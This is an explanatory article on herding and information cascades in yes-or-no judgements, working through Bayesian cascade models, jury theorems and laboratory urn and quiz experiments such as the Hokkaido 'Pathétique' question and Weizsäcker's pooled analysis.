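# Herding and information cascades in yes-or-no judgements: how people revise their answers when shown counts of earlier answers

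## What does it mean to judge after seeing how many others chose each answer?

A herd is a run of people who all make the same choice, whatever their reasons. An information cascade, which is one way a herd can form, is a state in which people choose the same option whatever their own information, so later people learn nothing new from their choices. Economists, psychologists and physicists have studied both with two-option questions, partly because the answers are easy to count and partly because each one reveals little of what the person knows.

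In 2011, students at Hokkaido University in Japan took a two-choice quiz on computers. One question asked whether Tchaikovsky or Beethoven is famous for the Symphony No. 6, the "Pathétique". The correct answer is Tchaikovsky. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2018) reproduce the screens in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*. A student first answered from memory. A later screen showed that the previous person had chosen Tchaikovsky and asked again. The last screen showed that, of the 31 people who had answered so far, 9 had chosen Tchaikovsky and 22 Beethoven, and the student chose once more.

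The student's private information is whatever she knows or has heard about the symphony that others cannot see. It can be wrong, since Beethoven wrote a famous piano sonata also called "Pathétique", and a half-remembered title can lead her to the wrong composer. The probability that a private clue points to the correct option is its signal accuracy, written q. A clue with q = 1/2 is no better than a coin toss, and a clue with q = 1 is always right.

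The numbers 9 and 22 are the counts, written nA and nB. The history length, r, is how many of the most recent answers the counts include. At r = 0 the student answers alone, at r = 1 she sees only the previous answer, and "all" means every earlier answer. On the Hokkaido screens, the latest person had chosen Tchaikovsky but most of the 31 had chosen Beethoven, so the two histories favour different answers.

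Counts don't show the order in which people answered or their reasons. Nine people might have chosen Tchaikovsky first and 22 Beethoven afterwards, or the two answers might have alternated for a while, and the student would see the same two numbers. Mori and colleagues note that the full sequence of choices contains much more information than the totals. The student also can't tell how many of the 22 remembered anything. Nearly all of them had seen earlier counts before answering, so some may only have been following the others.

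The students answered alone before they saw any counts, so the experimenters could observe revision, the change from the first answer to a later one. They attribute every such change to the counts. The quiz recorded which option each student chose but not how confident she was, so a student who dropped from 90% to 55% sure of Tchaikovsky would appear not to have changed at all.

### Herds and cascades

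The theory dates from 1992, when two papers reached the same idea independently. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each person also has a private clue, and all the clues are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the one person whose clue favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer the first person's clue. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the starting odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her clue was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for everyone who follows, so all 100 people eat at A.

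If the second person had followed her own clue, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and followed her own clue to B. Everyone behind her would have gone there too. The second person loses nothing by joining the first, but the people further back in the queue end up worse off. Banerjee calls this effect a herd externality.

The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), introduced the term "informational cascade" and defined a person as being in one if her action does not depend on her private signal. One of its examples is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the manuscript. In the simplest version of the model, a lead of two choices for one option is enough to start a cascade.

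*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that Banerjee's "herding" means essentially what the other paper means by a cascade, while economists at large use "herding" in several senses. The two words are worth keeping apart because an onlooker can see a herd but not a cascade. Someone is in a cascade if she would have made the same choice had her clue pointed the other way. If ten students in a row answer Tchaikovsky because all ten remember the record sleeve, they form a herd, but none of them is in a cascade.

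A single person can also be in a cascade before any herd has formed. Once the first diner in Banerjee's example walked into A, the second would have followed whatever her own clue favoured. She would therefore have been in a cascade even if her clue had favoured A and she had appeared to be following it. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues add a case in which a cascade ends a run of identical choices. When an option becomes less valuable as more people choose it, a long run can lead the next person to choose the alternative whatever her clue.

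We can therefore learn very little about cascades from choices alone. Çelen and Kariv (2004) addressed this problem in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* by eliciting subjects' beliefs as well as their choices.

### Following for information and following to fit in

Suppose the student switches to Beethoven. She may think that 22 people probably know something, or she may just dislike being the odd one out. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence leads a person to accept what she gets from others "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads her to conform to what others expect of her so that they will think well of her, or so that she will think well of herself. They remark that a measuring instrument can also change someone's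 mind about the length of a line, which hardly anyone would call conformity.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment used Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which a subject picks which of three lines matches a given one while the experimenter's accomplices unanimously give plainly wrong answers on two thirds of the trials. Some of the subjects, all students at New York University, sat face to face with three accomplices and spoke their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that they took for the answers of three fellow subjects. Over 36 trials, the subjects who spoke aloud gave the same wrong answer as the others 7.08 times on average, and those behind partitions 5.92 times. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the members of the groups that made the fewest errors, subjects behind partitions made more such errors, 12.47 on average, and seven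 of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

The average of 5.92 errors that subjects still made when separated by partitions is harder to interpret. Asch's subjects made well under one error each when they judged alone, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat the judgements of others as information even when nobody is watching. But they also reported that many subjects had not realised the others could not identify them, so some of those errors probably came from the wish to fit in.

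The 2011 quiz gave students little reason to act on that wish. They sat behind partitions, saw totals without names, and earned one yen for each correct answer whatever anyone else did. But the procedure may also have weakened the influence of the counts, because students gave their own answer before seeing them. When Deutsch and Gerard had subjects behind partitions write down their own judgement before seeing the others', errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37 with a sheet of paper and to 3.90 with an erasable pad. Answering first probably mattered less for students who were guessing, since they had little reason to stick to their answers.

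In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues list other causes of herding: the punishment of deviants, the gains from doing what everyone else does (such as driving on the same side of the road), and a preference for conformity. They argue that these herds become sturdier the longer they last, whereas a small piece of new information can overturn a cascade at any time.

### Urns and quizzes

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the theory into a game. One urn holds two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other holds one "a" and two "b". The experimenter picks an urn at random without revealing which. Players take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it came from, and the experimenter pays those who guess correctly. The ball is a private clue that points to the right urn with probability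 2/3. Later players hear the earlier guesses but never see the balls. Since the experimenter knows what each player drew, she can tell when someone has gone against their own clue and calculate what a perfect reasoner would have guessed. The game is artificial because everyone's clue is equally good and everyone knows it, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi relied instead on what their respondents already knew. They ran their quiz in 2010 and 2011, and published results from a further session in 2013. The questions were general knowledge, such as whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived in the Jurassic or the Cretaceous. People answered each question alone, then again while seeing counts of progressively more earlier answers. Nobody sets q in such an experiment. Mori and colleagues assume that each question divides people into informed respondents, who know the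 answer and ignore the counts, and herders, who do not know it and may follow them. They estimate the size of each group from the answers people gave alone. Using people's own knowledge is closer to ordinary life, but the division into two groups is a simplification, since a student with a faint memory of a concert programme belongs to neither.

### Three ways to be accurate

Whether the counts help depends on whose accuracy we measure. The average person's accuracy alone is the share of correct answers at r = 0, and their accuracy with counts is the share of correct answers after people have seen the counts. The majority's accuracy is the share of questions on which the more popular option is correct. On the "Pathétique" screen, 29% of the 31 earlier answers were correct, so the majority was wrong.

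A majority needs something to stand comparison with, and the natural benchmark is the independent majority, the option that most people choose when everyone answers alone. Pooling separate answers can do a great deal. Take three people whose clues each have an accuracy of 2/3, as in the urn game. All three are right with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 12/27. The majority is therefore right 20/27 of the time, or 74.1%, against 66.7% for one person. For any odd number of people n, the majority is right with probability

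P(n) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. With q = 2/3 this gives 79.0% for five people and 82.7% for seven.

The improvement comes from close votes, because two newcomers can change the verdict of an odd-sized group only if it was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. When three people become five, the newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability 8/81 and overturn a right one with probability 4/81. The difference, 4/81, is the 4.9-point rise from 74.1% to 79.0%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is q to 1 − q, so adding people helps only if q is above one half. At q = 1/2 a larger group is no better than a single person, and below that it is worse. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, for example, a majority of seven is right 29.0% of the time.

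This is the oldest of the jury theorems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It requires that each person do better than chance and that their errors be independent, meaning one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem from weaker premises, in which large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. Errors can be linked even when nobody sees anyone else's answer. For example, Beethoven's sonata could mislead a roomful of students who had never spoken to each other.

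Seeing others' answers links people's answers more directly. Suppose seven people each have a clue that is right two thirds of the time. The first three answer alone, and the other four copy whichever option has the most votes. The majority of the seven is then always the majority of the first three, which is right 74.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% if all seven answered alone. Copying is still reasonable for each person. A fourth person who weighs her own clue against three independent answers can at most turn a two-to-one lead into a tie, so she cannot do better than 74.1%. The people after her cannot either, because her copied answer adds no information. Seeing the counts raises the average person's accuracy from 66.7% to 70.9% but lowers the majority's accuracy by 8.6 points. If everyone copies the first person, the majority is right two thirds of the time, however large the group.

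## What would a perfect reasoner do with the counts?

The copiers in that group of seven followed a fixed rule of joining whichever option was ahead. A perfect reasoner instead uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each option is, given her own clue and the choices she can see, and picks the more likely one. She assumes that everyone before her did the same, so she asks what each of them must have known to choose as they did.

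The standard model of a perfect reasoner derives from the 1992 paper that introduced informational cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues call it the "Simple Binary Model" in their review. The correct option is A or B, with equal chances. People answer once each, in turn. Each person has one private clue, which is right with the same probability q, above one half, and errors in the clues are independent. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. She wants only to be right, and if the two options look equally likely, she follows her own clue. Everyone knows all of this about everyone else.

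### Why a lead of two outweighs a clue

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. Before anyone has a clue, the odds of A against B are 1 to 1. A clue for A turns up with probability q if A is correct and 1 − q if B is, so it multiplies the odds of A by q/(1 − q). A clue for B divides them by the same amount. After a clues for A and b clues for B,

odds of A to B = (q / (1 − q))ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

Only the difference between the number of clues on each side matters, so nine clues against seven shift the odds as much as two against none. In Anderson and Holt's urn game, where q = 2/3, each clue doubles or halves the odds.

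The first player in that game announces the urn that her ball favours, so the second player can infer which ball she drew. If his own ball agrees with hers, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that urn and he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the odds are 1 to 1 and he follows his own ball. His choice matches his ball in both cases, so later players can infer his ball too.

Suppose both chose A. The third player starts from odds of 4 to 1 before she looks at her ball. If her ball favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so A is still correct with probability 2/3 and she chooses it. She would also choose A if her ball favoured A, so she is in a cascade. Everyone after her starts from the same odds of 4 to 1 and faces the same decision, as in Banerjee's queue. If one of the first two players had chosen A and the other B, their balls would have cancelled out, and the third would have been in the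 same position as the first.

The same reasoning holds for any q above 1/2. If one option leads by two and a player's clue favours the other, the net evidence is one clue for the leading option. The odds in its favour are q/(1 − q), which is greater than 1, so she chooses it. If the lead is one, a contrary clue produces a tie and she follows her clue.

A lead of more than two gives a perfect reasoner no more evidence than a lead of two. Haddadan and Gao (2026) explain in *Social Learning of Ranking* that a player who sees a lead of three or more can tell that the most recent choices were copies. If she leaves them out, a lead of two remains.

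If the students in the Hokkaido quiz had been playing this game, a perfect reasoner could work backwards from their counts in this way. With 9 choices for Tchaikovsky and 22 for Beethoven, the first 18 students must have split evenly, pair by pair. The 19th and 20th must both have had clues for Beethoven, and the last 11 must have copied. But a pair splits with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half, so nine split pairs in a row have at most a 1 in 512 chance. These counts therefore suggest that the students were not perfect reasoners with equally good clues, and probably neither condition held.

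### How often the group ends up right

We can track the group with a single number, the count of correct choices minus the count of incorrect ones. It starts at 0. While it is −1, 0 or +1, each person follows their own clue, so it goes up by one with probability q and down by one with probability 1 − q. Once it reaches +2 or −2, everyone after that copies the majority. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers.

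The walk can reach a wall only after an even number of steps, so it helps to take people in pairs. Starting from a tie, both members of a pair have correct clues with probability q², both have wrong clues with probability (1 − q)², and otherwise the tie returns and the next pair starts afresh. At q = 2/3 these probabilities are 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Five pairs in nine settle the matter, and four of those five settle it correctly. The probability that the group ends up in a correct cascade is therefore

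q² / (q² + (1 − q)²) = 0.80.

Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015) derive this formula for the same tie rule in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*. Their appendix gives the correct denominator, q² + (1 − q)², but their main text misprints it as q² + (1 − q²), which equals 1 and would make the group right only 44% of the time. Haddadan and Gao get the equivalent 1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)²) by treating the problem as one of a gambler who plays until she is two coins ahead or behind.

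At q = 2/3, an average of 3.6 people act on their own clues before a cascade starts, and the average stays below four for every q above one half. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is 1.7%. The first two people are each right 66.7% of the time, the third and fourth 74.1%, the fifth and sixth 77.4%, and the seventh and eighth 78.8%. Everyone after that is right between 78.8% and 80% of the time. A thousand perfect reasoners therefore end up about as accurate as a majority vote of five to seven people who answered alone.

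The gap is wider when clues are weak. If q = 0.51, the majority of 10,001 people answering alone would be right about 98% of the time. The same people answering in sequence would end up right 52% of the time.

The outcome depends heavily on who happens to go first. If the first answer is correct, the second is also correct with probability q, and a correct cascade follows. Otherwise the counts are tied again and the group has its usual chance of a correct cascade, which is 80% at q = 2/3. The total chance is then 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/5 = 14/15, or 93%. If the first answer is wrong, the second person needs a correct clue just to restore the tie, so the chance is 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15, or 53%. The gap is 0.40, and in general it equals q(1 − q)/(q² + (1 − q)²).

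| Signal accuracy q | Group ends up right | After a correct first answer | After a wrong first answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 52.0% | 76.5% | 26.5% | 50.0 |
| 0.60 | 69.2% | 87.7% | 41.5% | 46.2 |
| 2/3 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 40.0 |
| 0.80 | 94.1% | 98.8% | 75.3% | 23.5 |
| 0.90 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 |

The first answer influences the group most when the clues are least informative. When clues are nearly useless, the first answer is correct only slightly more often than chance, but the group is almost three times as likely to end up right after a correct first answer as after a wrong one.

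These figures also depend on the tie rule. In the original 1992 model, a person who faces a tie tosses a coin. The second person then copies a correct first answer half the time when her clue is wrong, and a wrong one half the time when her clue is right. At q = 2/3, the group's chance of ending up right drops to 5/7, or 71.4%. If she always copies in a tie, as Banerjee's second diner did, a cascade starts at once and the group is right 66.7% of the time. The person who faces the tie loses nothing under any of these rules, so the loss falls on the people after her, which is Banerjee's herd externality. Bikhchandani and colleagues correctly remark that the tie rule doesn't affect the qualitative results, but here it changes the group's chance of being right by up to 13 points.

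### Why one public clue can break a cascade

Suppose that 1,000 players in a row have chosen A. The next player's odds in favour of A are still 4 to 1, because only the first two choices provide evidence. Now the experimenter draws another ball from the urn and shows it to everyone. It favours B, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. If the next player's own ball also favours B, the odds fall to 1 to 1 and she follows her ball. Her choice depends on her own ball again, so the cascade is over.

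Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if a single public clue, no better than the private ones, could break it. In the basic model, every cascade stays fragile for as long as it lasts. The size of the majority is almost no guide here to how sure anyone should be, even though a strong majority normally looks like strong evidence.

Showing one extra ball after a cascade has started raises the group's eventual accuracy from 80% to 85.3%. If the cascade was wrong, the ball has a 2/3 chance of being correct, which would bring the group back to one step behind, where a wrong first answer would have left it. From there, the group has a 53% chance of ending up right. If the cascade was right and the ball is misleading, the group falls back to one step ahead and still ends up right 93% of the time.

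Showing the same ball before anyone has answered doesn't help, because it only takes the place of the first person's choice, and the group still ends up right 80% of the time. Showing a ball whose accuracy is a little above 2/3 makes the group less accurate. Everyone, including the first person, should then follow that ball even against their own clue, so the group is right only a little more than two thirds of the time.

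When a slightly better-informed person answers first, the others' clues also stay hidden, because everyone defers to her immediately. If she answers later, the people before her have already revealed their clues. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still vote in a similar order.

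### Counts without the order

In the basic model, someone who sees only nA and nB decides just as well as someone who also sees the order of the answers, because every order that perfect reasoners could have produced with those totals leads to the same decision. To make that decision, she needs to know only the lead.

Suppose each person sees only the previous answer, so r = 1. The second person follows her own clue, so her answer reveals exactly one clue to the third. If the third person's clue is contrary, the two clues tie, and she follows her own too. The same goes for everyone after her, so no cascade starts and everybody is right two thirds of the time. Seeing all the counts gives people better odds, but it occasionally leads to a wrong cascade that lasts. The pattern is less simple when clues vary in strength. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta,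 Guarino and Huck, summarises a model of this kind by Çelen and Kariv, in which long stretches of uniform behaviour give way to sudden switches, and the stretches grow longer and the switches rarer.

The order of earlier answers starts to matter when some people know more than others. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, show that a person who sees only the counts should then sometimes go against her own information and join the smaller group. An option chosen early tends to attract followers, so if an option has few supporters, they are more likely to have chosen it late, after most people had gone the other way, which a person does only if she has good reason to.

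Suppose one person in ten knows the answer for certain and the rest know nothing. Everyone sees the counts of earlier choices but not their order. The second person copies the first unless he knows the answer, because the first might have known it. If the first two chose the same option, the third person copies them unless she knows the answer. If they chose different options, she can infer that the second person knew the answer, since otherwise he would have copied the first. But she can't tell which choice was his, so she has to guess unless she knows the answer herself. Now suppose the fourth person knows nothing and sees two choices for A and one for B, which could have been made in only three orders.

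| Order | What must have happened | Correct option | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | The third person went against a lead of two, so she knew | B | 47% |
| A, B, A | The second person went against the first, so he knew; the third guessed wrongly | B | 24% |
| B, A, A | The second person went against the first, so he knew; the third knew or guessed correctly | A | 29% |

The fourth person should choose B, which has half as many supporters and is correct 71% of the time. If she had seen the order of the answers, she would have been certain. The minority's advantage shrinks as more people know the answer, and in this example it disappears when half of them do. Callander and Hörner give similar general conditions. People must differ enough in what they know, and the well informed must not be too common. But they also find cases where most people are well informed and it is still best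 to follow a lone dissenter.

The argument assumes that the people before the fourth person never go against a majority by mistake, and that she believes this. If one person in ten hits the wrong key, a lone dissenter is about as likely to be careless as knowledgeable, and the case for joining him is much weaker. In *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) tested a game of this type, in which each player had a small chance of knowing the answer for certain. Players who saw only counts tended to follow the majority.

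The Hokkaido student would have needed to know the order of the answers for the same reason. If the nine people who chose Tchaikovsky did so after Beethoven was well ahead, they went against the majority, which suggests that they knew the symphony. If those nine had all answered first, then someone chose Beethoven when the score was nine to nothing for Tchaikovsky, which would suggest that the answer was Beethoven.

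### When only one option leaves a trace

Sometimes people can count only one of the two choices. We can look up how many people have bought a car, for example, but not how many considered it and decided against it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) study this case in *Aggregate information cascades*. In their model, people decide in random order whether to choose the visible option, see only how many others have chosen it, and don't know how many people came before them. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck prove that a cascade can form on the visible option but never on the invisible one.

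A cascade on the invisible option cannot form at any count. Suppose one formed when the visible count was zero, so that people refused whatever their clues said. The first person sees a zero, so she would refuse, and so would everyone after her. The count would then be zero whether the visible option was good or bad. A zero would therefore be no evidence, and a person with a favourable clue should follow it, which contradicts the supposition. Since a higher count is never worse news than a lower one, a person with a favourable clue should follow it at every other count too.

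Cavatorta and colleagues give the numbers for q = 0.7. In a group of three, a person with a favourable clue who sees a count of zero is equally likely to be first, second or third. If the option is good, the probabilities of a zero in those positions are 1, 0.3 and 0.09, because everyone before her must have had a misleading clue. If it is bad, they are 1, 0.7 and 0.49. The totals are 1.39 and 2.19, so the zero is evidence that the option is bad, but her favourable clue multiplies the odds by 7/3 and leaves them at 1.48 to 1 in favour. The odds fall to 1.03 to 1 in a group of ten and 1.001 to 1 in a group of 19. A favourable clue always outweighs the zero, but in a large group it hardly matters whether she follows it.

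Someone with an unfavourable clue should still choose the visible option if at least two others have chosen it in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of 19. The threshold rises with the size of the group because two choices out of a possible 18 may mean that many people declined. In the group of ten, a person should join four others even though the other five may have turned the option down.

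Confidence also grows with the count here, whereas in the basic model the odds stop moving when a cascade starts. In the group of ten, a person with an unfavourable clue has odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the visible option when she sees four choices, and 12.7 to 1 when she sees nine. A count of nine means that she is last and nobody declined, so the first four people must all have had favourable clues. Her own clue cancels one of these, leaving three, so the odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1.

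These results hold only if people have no idea of their place in the queue. In a related model by Herrera and Hörner, which Cavatorta and colleagues describe, people know when they are deciding. Someone who arrives late and sees few yes answers can suspect that others have already said no, so cascades can form on both options. Guarino and colleagues' working paper, *When half the truth is better than the truth*, suggests that a health agency might do best to withhold some information from the public. Showing only how many people took up a treatment would rule out a cascade against it, which would help if the treatment works but do harm if it doesn't.

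### When the crowd learns the truth after all

Perfect reasoners get stuck in the basic model because no clue is strong enough to overrule a lead of two. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that the outcome depends on how strong clues can be. If no private clue can make a person more than, say, 90% sure, the group may settle on the wrong option for good. The group eventually settles on the right one if, for any level of confidence short of certainty, there is some chance that a person's clue will take her past it.

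Suppose that one student in a thousand has played the "Pathétique" symphony in an orchestra and is certain that Tchaikovsky wrote it. Everyone else has a clue that is right two thirds of the time, and everyone can see the order of the answers. A wrong run of Beethoven answers can last a long time, but eventually an orchestra player says Tchaikovsky. The next student knows that an ordinary clue would not have made anyone break the run, so she follows the player. Orchestra players never break a run of Tchaikovsky answers, because they agree with it.

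The run also becomes stronger evidence as it grows, which never happens in the basic model. Each further Beethoven answer comes from someone who was not an orchestra player, and this multiplies the odds in favour of Beethoven by 1000/999. Odds of about 4 to 1 rise to about 11 to 1 after a thousand more identical answers, and to about 600 to 1 after five thousand.

The general proof uses the same idea. If the group's confidence levelled off short of certainty, each new person would have some fixed chance of getting a clue strong enough to go against the majority. Every choice would then give onlookers a little information, and because the choices never end, their confidence could not level off.

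In this setting, a herd can form without a cascade. When clues can be of unlimited strength, everyone eventually makes the same choice, but nobody is ever in a cascade, because a strong enough clue would still have changed any person's choice. The same can happen when strength has a limit but varies smoothly up to it. Smith and Sørensen give an example in which people's confidence gets closer and closer to the point at which they would ignore their clues but never reaches it. The chance that the next person breaks away shrinks so fast that eventually nobody does, and the group may be stuck on the wrong option, as in a cascade.

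Besides strong clues, the theorem requires that everyone wants the same thing, as people answering a quiz do, and knows roughly how good other people's clues are. Smith and Sørensen show that when tastes differ, choices can stay split forever and people can stop learning anything decisive from the history. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Chen in which people don't know how good others' clues are and prepare for the worst case. Someone thinking of leaving the crowd then worries that the people in it are very well informed, and she stays, so cascades can form even when there is no limit to how strong clues can be.

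Learning may also take a very long time. With one orchestra player per thousand students, a wrong run lasts about a thousand answers on average. When very strong clues are rarer still, the group is certain to settle on the right option eventually, but the expected wait can be infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish clues that are extremely rare and extremely strong from clues that don't exist. In a laboratory group of 30 or 60 people, a wrong run that would have ended at the thousandth answer looks the same as one that would have lasted forever.

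## Do people follow others when the evidence says they should?

A perfect reasoner chooses any option that leads by two answers, whatever her own clue suggests. Real players have reason to hesitate, since the people who answered before them may have misread a ball, misjudged the odds or guessed. Since the 1990s experimenters have tested how much evidence people need before they go against their own clue. Most have found that people need more than Bayes' rule requires, but the experimenters disagree about how much more.

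### The first urn game

Anderson and Holt ran 12 sessions, each with six University of Virginia undergraduates and 15 rounds. In each round, the students drew their balls and announced their guesses in a random order, earning $2 for each correct guess. With the urns described earlier, where q = 2/3, the early guesses should have started a cascade in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73%). Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn, which should happen in one in five cascades even among perfect reasoners.

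The 73% figure is good evidence that players often went along with others, but much weaker evidence of how they reasoned. When one urn leads by two guesses, 60% of the next players draw a ball that agrees with the lead, and they would make the same guess if they ignored everyone else. The other 40% can reach the guess the evidence supports by adding their own ball to the earlier guesses and choosing the urn with the larger total. With these urns, counting this way leads to the same guesses as perfect reasoning.

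In six of the sessions, Anderson and Holt used urns for which simply counting the earlier guesses and one's own draw often gives the wrong answer. Urn A held six "a" balls and one "b", and urn B held five "a" balls and two "b". A "b" ball doubles the odds of urn B, but an "a" ball multiplies the odds of urn A by only 6/5. If the first two players guess A and the third draws a "b", the count is two to one for A. Bayes' rule gives odds for urn A of (6/5)² to 2, or 0.72 to 1, so the probability of urn B is 58%. If all players reason perfectly, a guess of B by any of the first three starts a cascade, whereas a cascade on A takes four guesses of A in a row.

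Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, reanalysed the data from these six sessions. Bayes' rule matched 78.8% of the guesses, and the simpler rule of following one's own ball matched 71.8%. In the 79 guesses where counting heads and Bayes' rule give different answers, players gave the Bayesian answer 39 times, about what chance would produce. They gave it in 21 of the 30 cases where their own ball favoured it, and in 18 of the 49 where it did not. Practice didn't help much. Across the nine sessions in which the experimenters showed no extra balls to the whole group, 84 of 108 guesses were correct in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

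### An exam question

Huck and Oechssler also wanted to know whether people who join a cascade understand why they should. In an urn game, a player can't be sure how the others reasoned, so going against them may be sensible. To remove that doubt, Huck and Oechssler put the problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayes' rule, and told the students to suppose that everyone before them had decided rationally. Each of the 63 students got one of three versions. The correct choice earned four points, about 5% of the final grade, and a correct explanation earned another four. In every version, A started with a 49% chance of being correct, slightly less than B.

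| Earlier choices (accuracy of those people's clues) | Student's own clue (accuracy) | Correct answer | Chance that it is right | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.90) | A (0.90) | B | 51% | 6 of 21 |
| A, A (0.60) | B (0.65) | A | 54% | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B (0.60) | A (0.65) | A | 54% | 16 of 21 |

The version most students got right was the one with four earlier choices, which looks the hardest. The student has to see that only the first B reveals a clue, because the second person would have chosen B whatever her clue was, and the rest copied. She then has one clue for B to weigh against a slightly better clue of her own. This is also the only version where the correct answer agrees with the student's own clue. In all, 45 of the 63 students (71.4%) chose the option their own clue favoured, and only 29 (46%) chose the correct one. The paper's text gives the second figure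 as 53%, which doesn't match its own table.

The explanations were worse. No student gave the correct reasoning in the two versions where they should have followed others, and only 3 of 21 did in the third. About 40% considered only their own clue or gave it too much weight, and about a quarter tried to use Bayes' rule and got it wrong. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the study with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

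The exam is better evidence about people's reasoning than about their trust in others. Only a one-point tilt in the starting odds broke the tie, so the chances were 51% against 49%, and someone who followed her own clue in real life would lose almost nothing. In Anderson and Holt's urn experiment, a person whose own ball points the other way has a 67% chance of being right if she joins a lead of two. Most players did join, probably without doing any algebra.

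### Thirteen experiments pooled

Weizsäcker (2008), in *Do we follow others when we should?*, pooled the results of 13 urn games and found a way to judge players without assuming that any earlier player reasoned perfectly.

Weizsäcker calculated how often contradicting one's clue would have won the prize in each situation, and compared this payoff with how often players did go against their clue. For example, if the urn was A on 60% of the occasions in one experiment when a player saw two guesses of A and drew a "b", then guessing A would have won 60% of the time. This payoff already allows for the mistakes of earlier players. Someone who knew the payoffs would contradict her clue whenever they exceeded 50%.

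The players needed far more than that. They contradicted their own clue half the time only when the payoff of doing so reached 0.68, which means the odds were about 2 to 1 that the clue was wrong. When following others was the better choice, they earned 53% of the possible payoffs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The journal version, *Do we follow others when we should?* (2010), also puts the threshold at 2 to 1.

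How badly players did depended on the earlier guesses. Weizsäcker's appendix separates the rounds in which everyone so far had made the same guess. In those rounds, early players mostly followed their own clue, but later ones learned from the others fairly quickly. When the earlier guesses were mixed, players who should have gone against their clue went against it much less often.

### The reply

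Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that luck affects the payoffs Weizsäcker calculated. Players are told how good their clue is and how likely each urn is at the start, but Weizsäcker's method in effect estimates both numbers from the sample.

When the evidence is exactly balanced, contradicting one's clue is right 50% of the time, so the players who follow their clue, as most do, lose nothing by it. If this situation comes up 20 times, there is about a one in four chance that the clue is wrong 12 or more times. Contradicting it then appears to be right at least 60% of the time, and the players who sensibly followed their clue look stubborn. In four of the treatments in both data sets, the method even made it seem better for the first player of a round to go against her clue, which can't be true when nobody else has guessed yet.

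To see how much the method of calculating payoffs affects the result, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how idealised players would choose. These players judge the odds correctly but make mistakes, especially when the two options are nearly as good as each other, so a fair test should find no bias in them. When the payoffs were calculated from the sample, these players contradicted their clue half the time only when the payoff from doing so reached about 0.66, close to the 0.68 that Weizsäcker found in real people. When the payoffs were calculated from the true clue accuracy and starting odds, the threshold was 0.5, as it should be.

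They then used the true numbers to repeat the analysis on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of those decisions were also in the earlier analysis. Real players still failed the test, but by less.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff at which half the players contradict their clue | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| How often players chose correctly when following others was best | 44% | 60% |

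When their own clue was the better guide, players followed it 92% of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also calculated that players earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when they should have gone against their clue, and 93% when they should have followed it. They conclude that people are "moderately successful" at learning from others. The 87% is less impressive than it looks beside Weizsäcker's 53%, because the two figures use different scales. If the best choice wins 62% of the time, tossing a coin earns 50/62, or 81%, of what the best choice would.

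Weizsäcker's appendix offers some support for the criticism. The fitted straight line reaches one half at a payoff of 0.75 for situations that came up more than 10 times, 0.73 for more than 30 and 0.66 for more than 100. The critics would expect this fall because luck matters less in situations that occur often, though those situations also tend to come early in a round, when there is less to work out. But 0.66 is still well above 0.5, and luck can't have had much influence on a payoff calculated from more than 100 cases.

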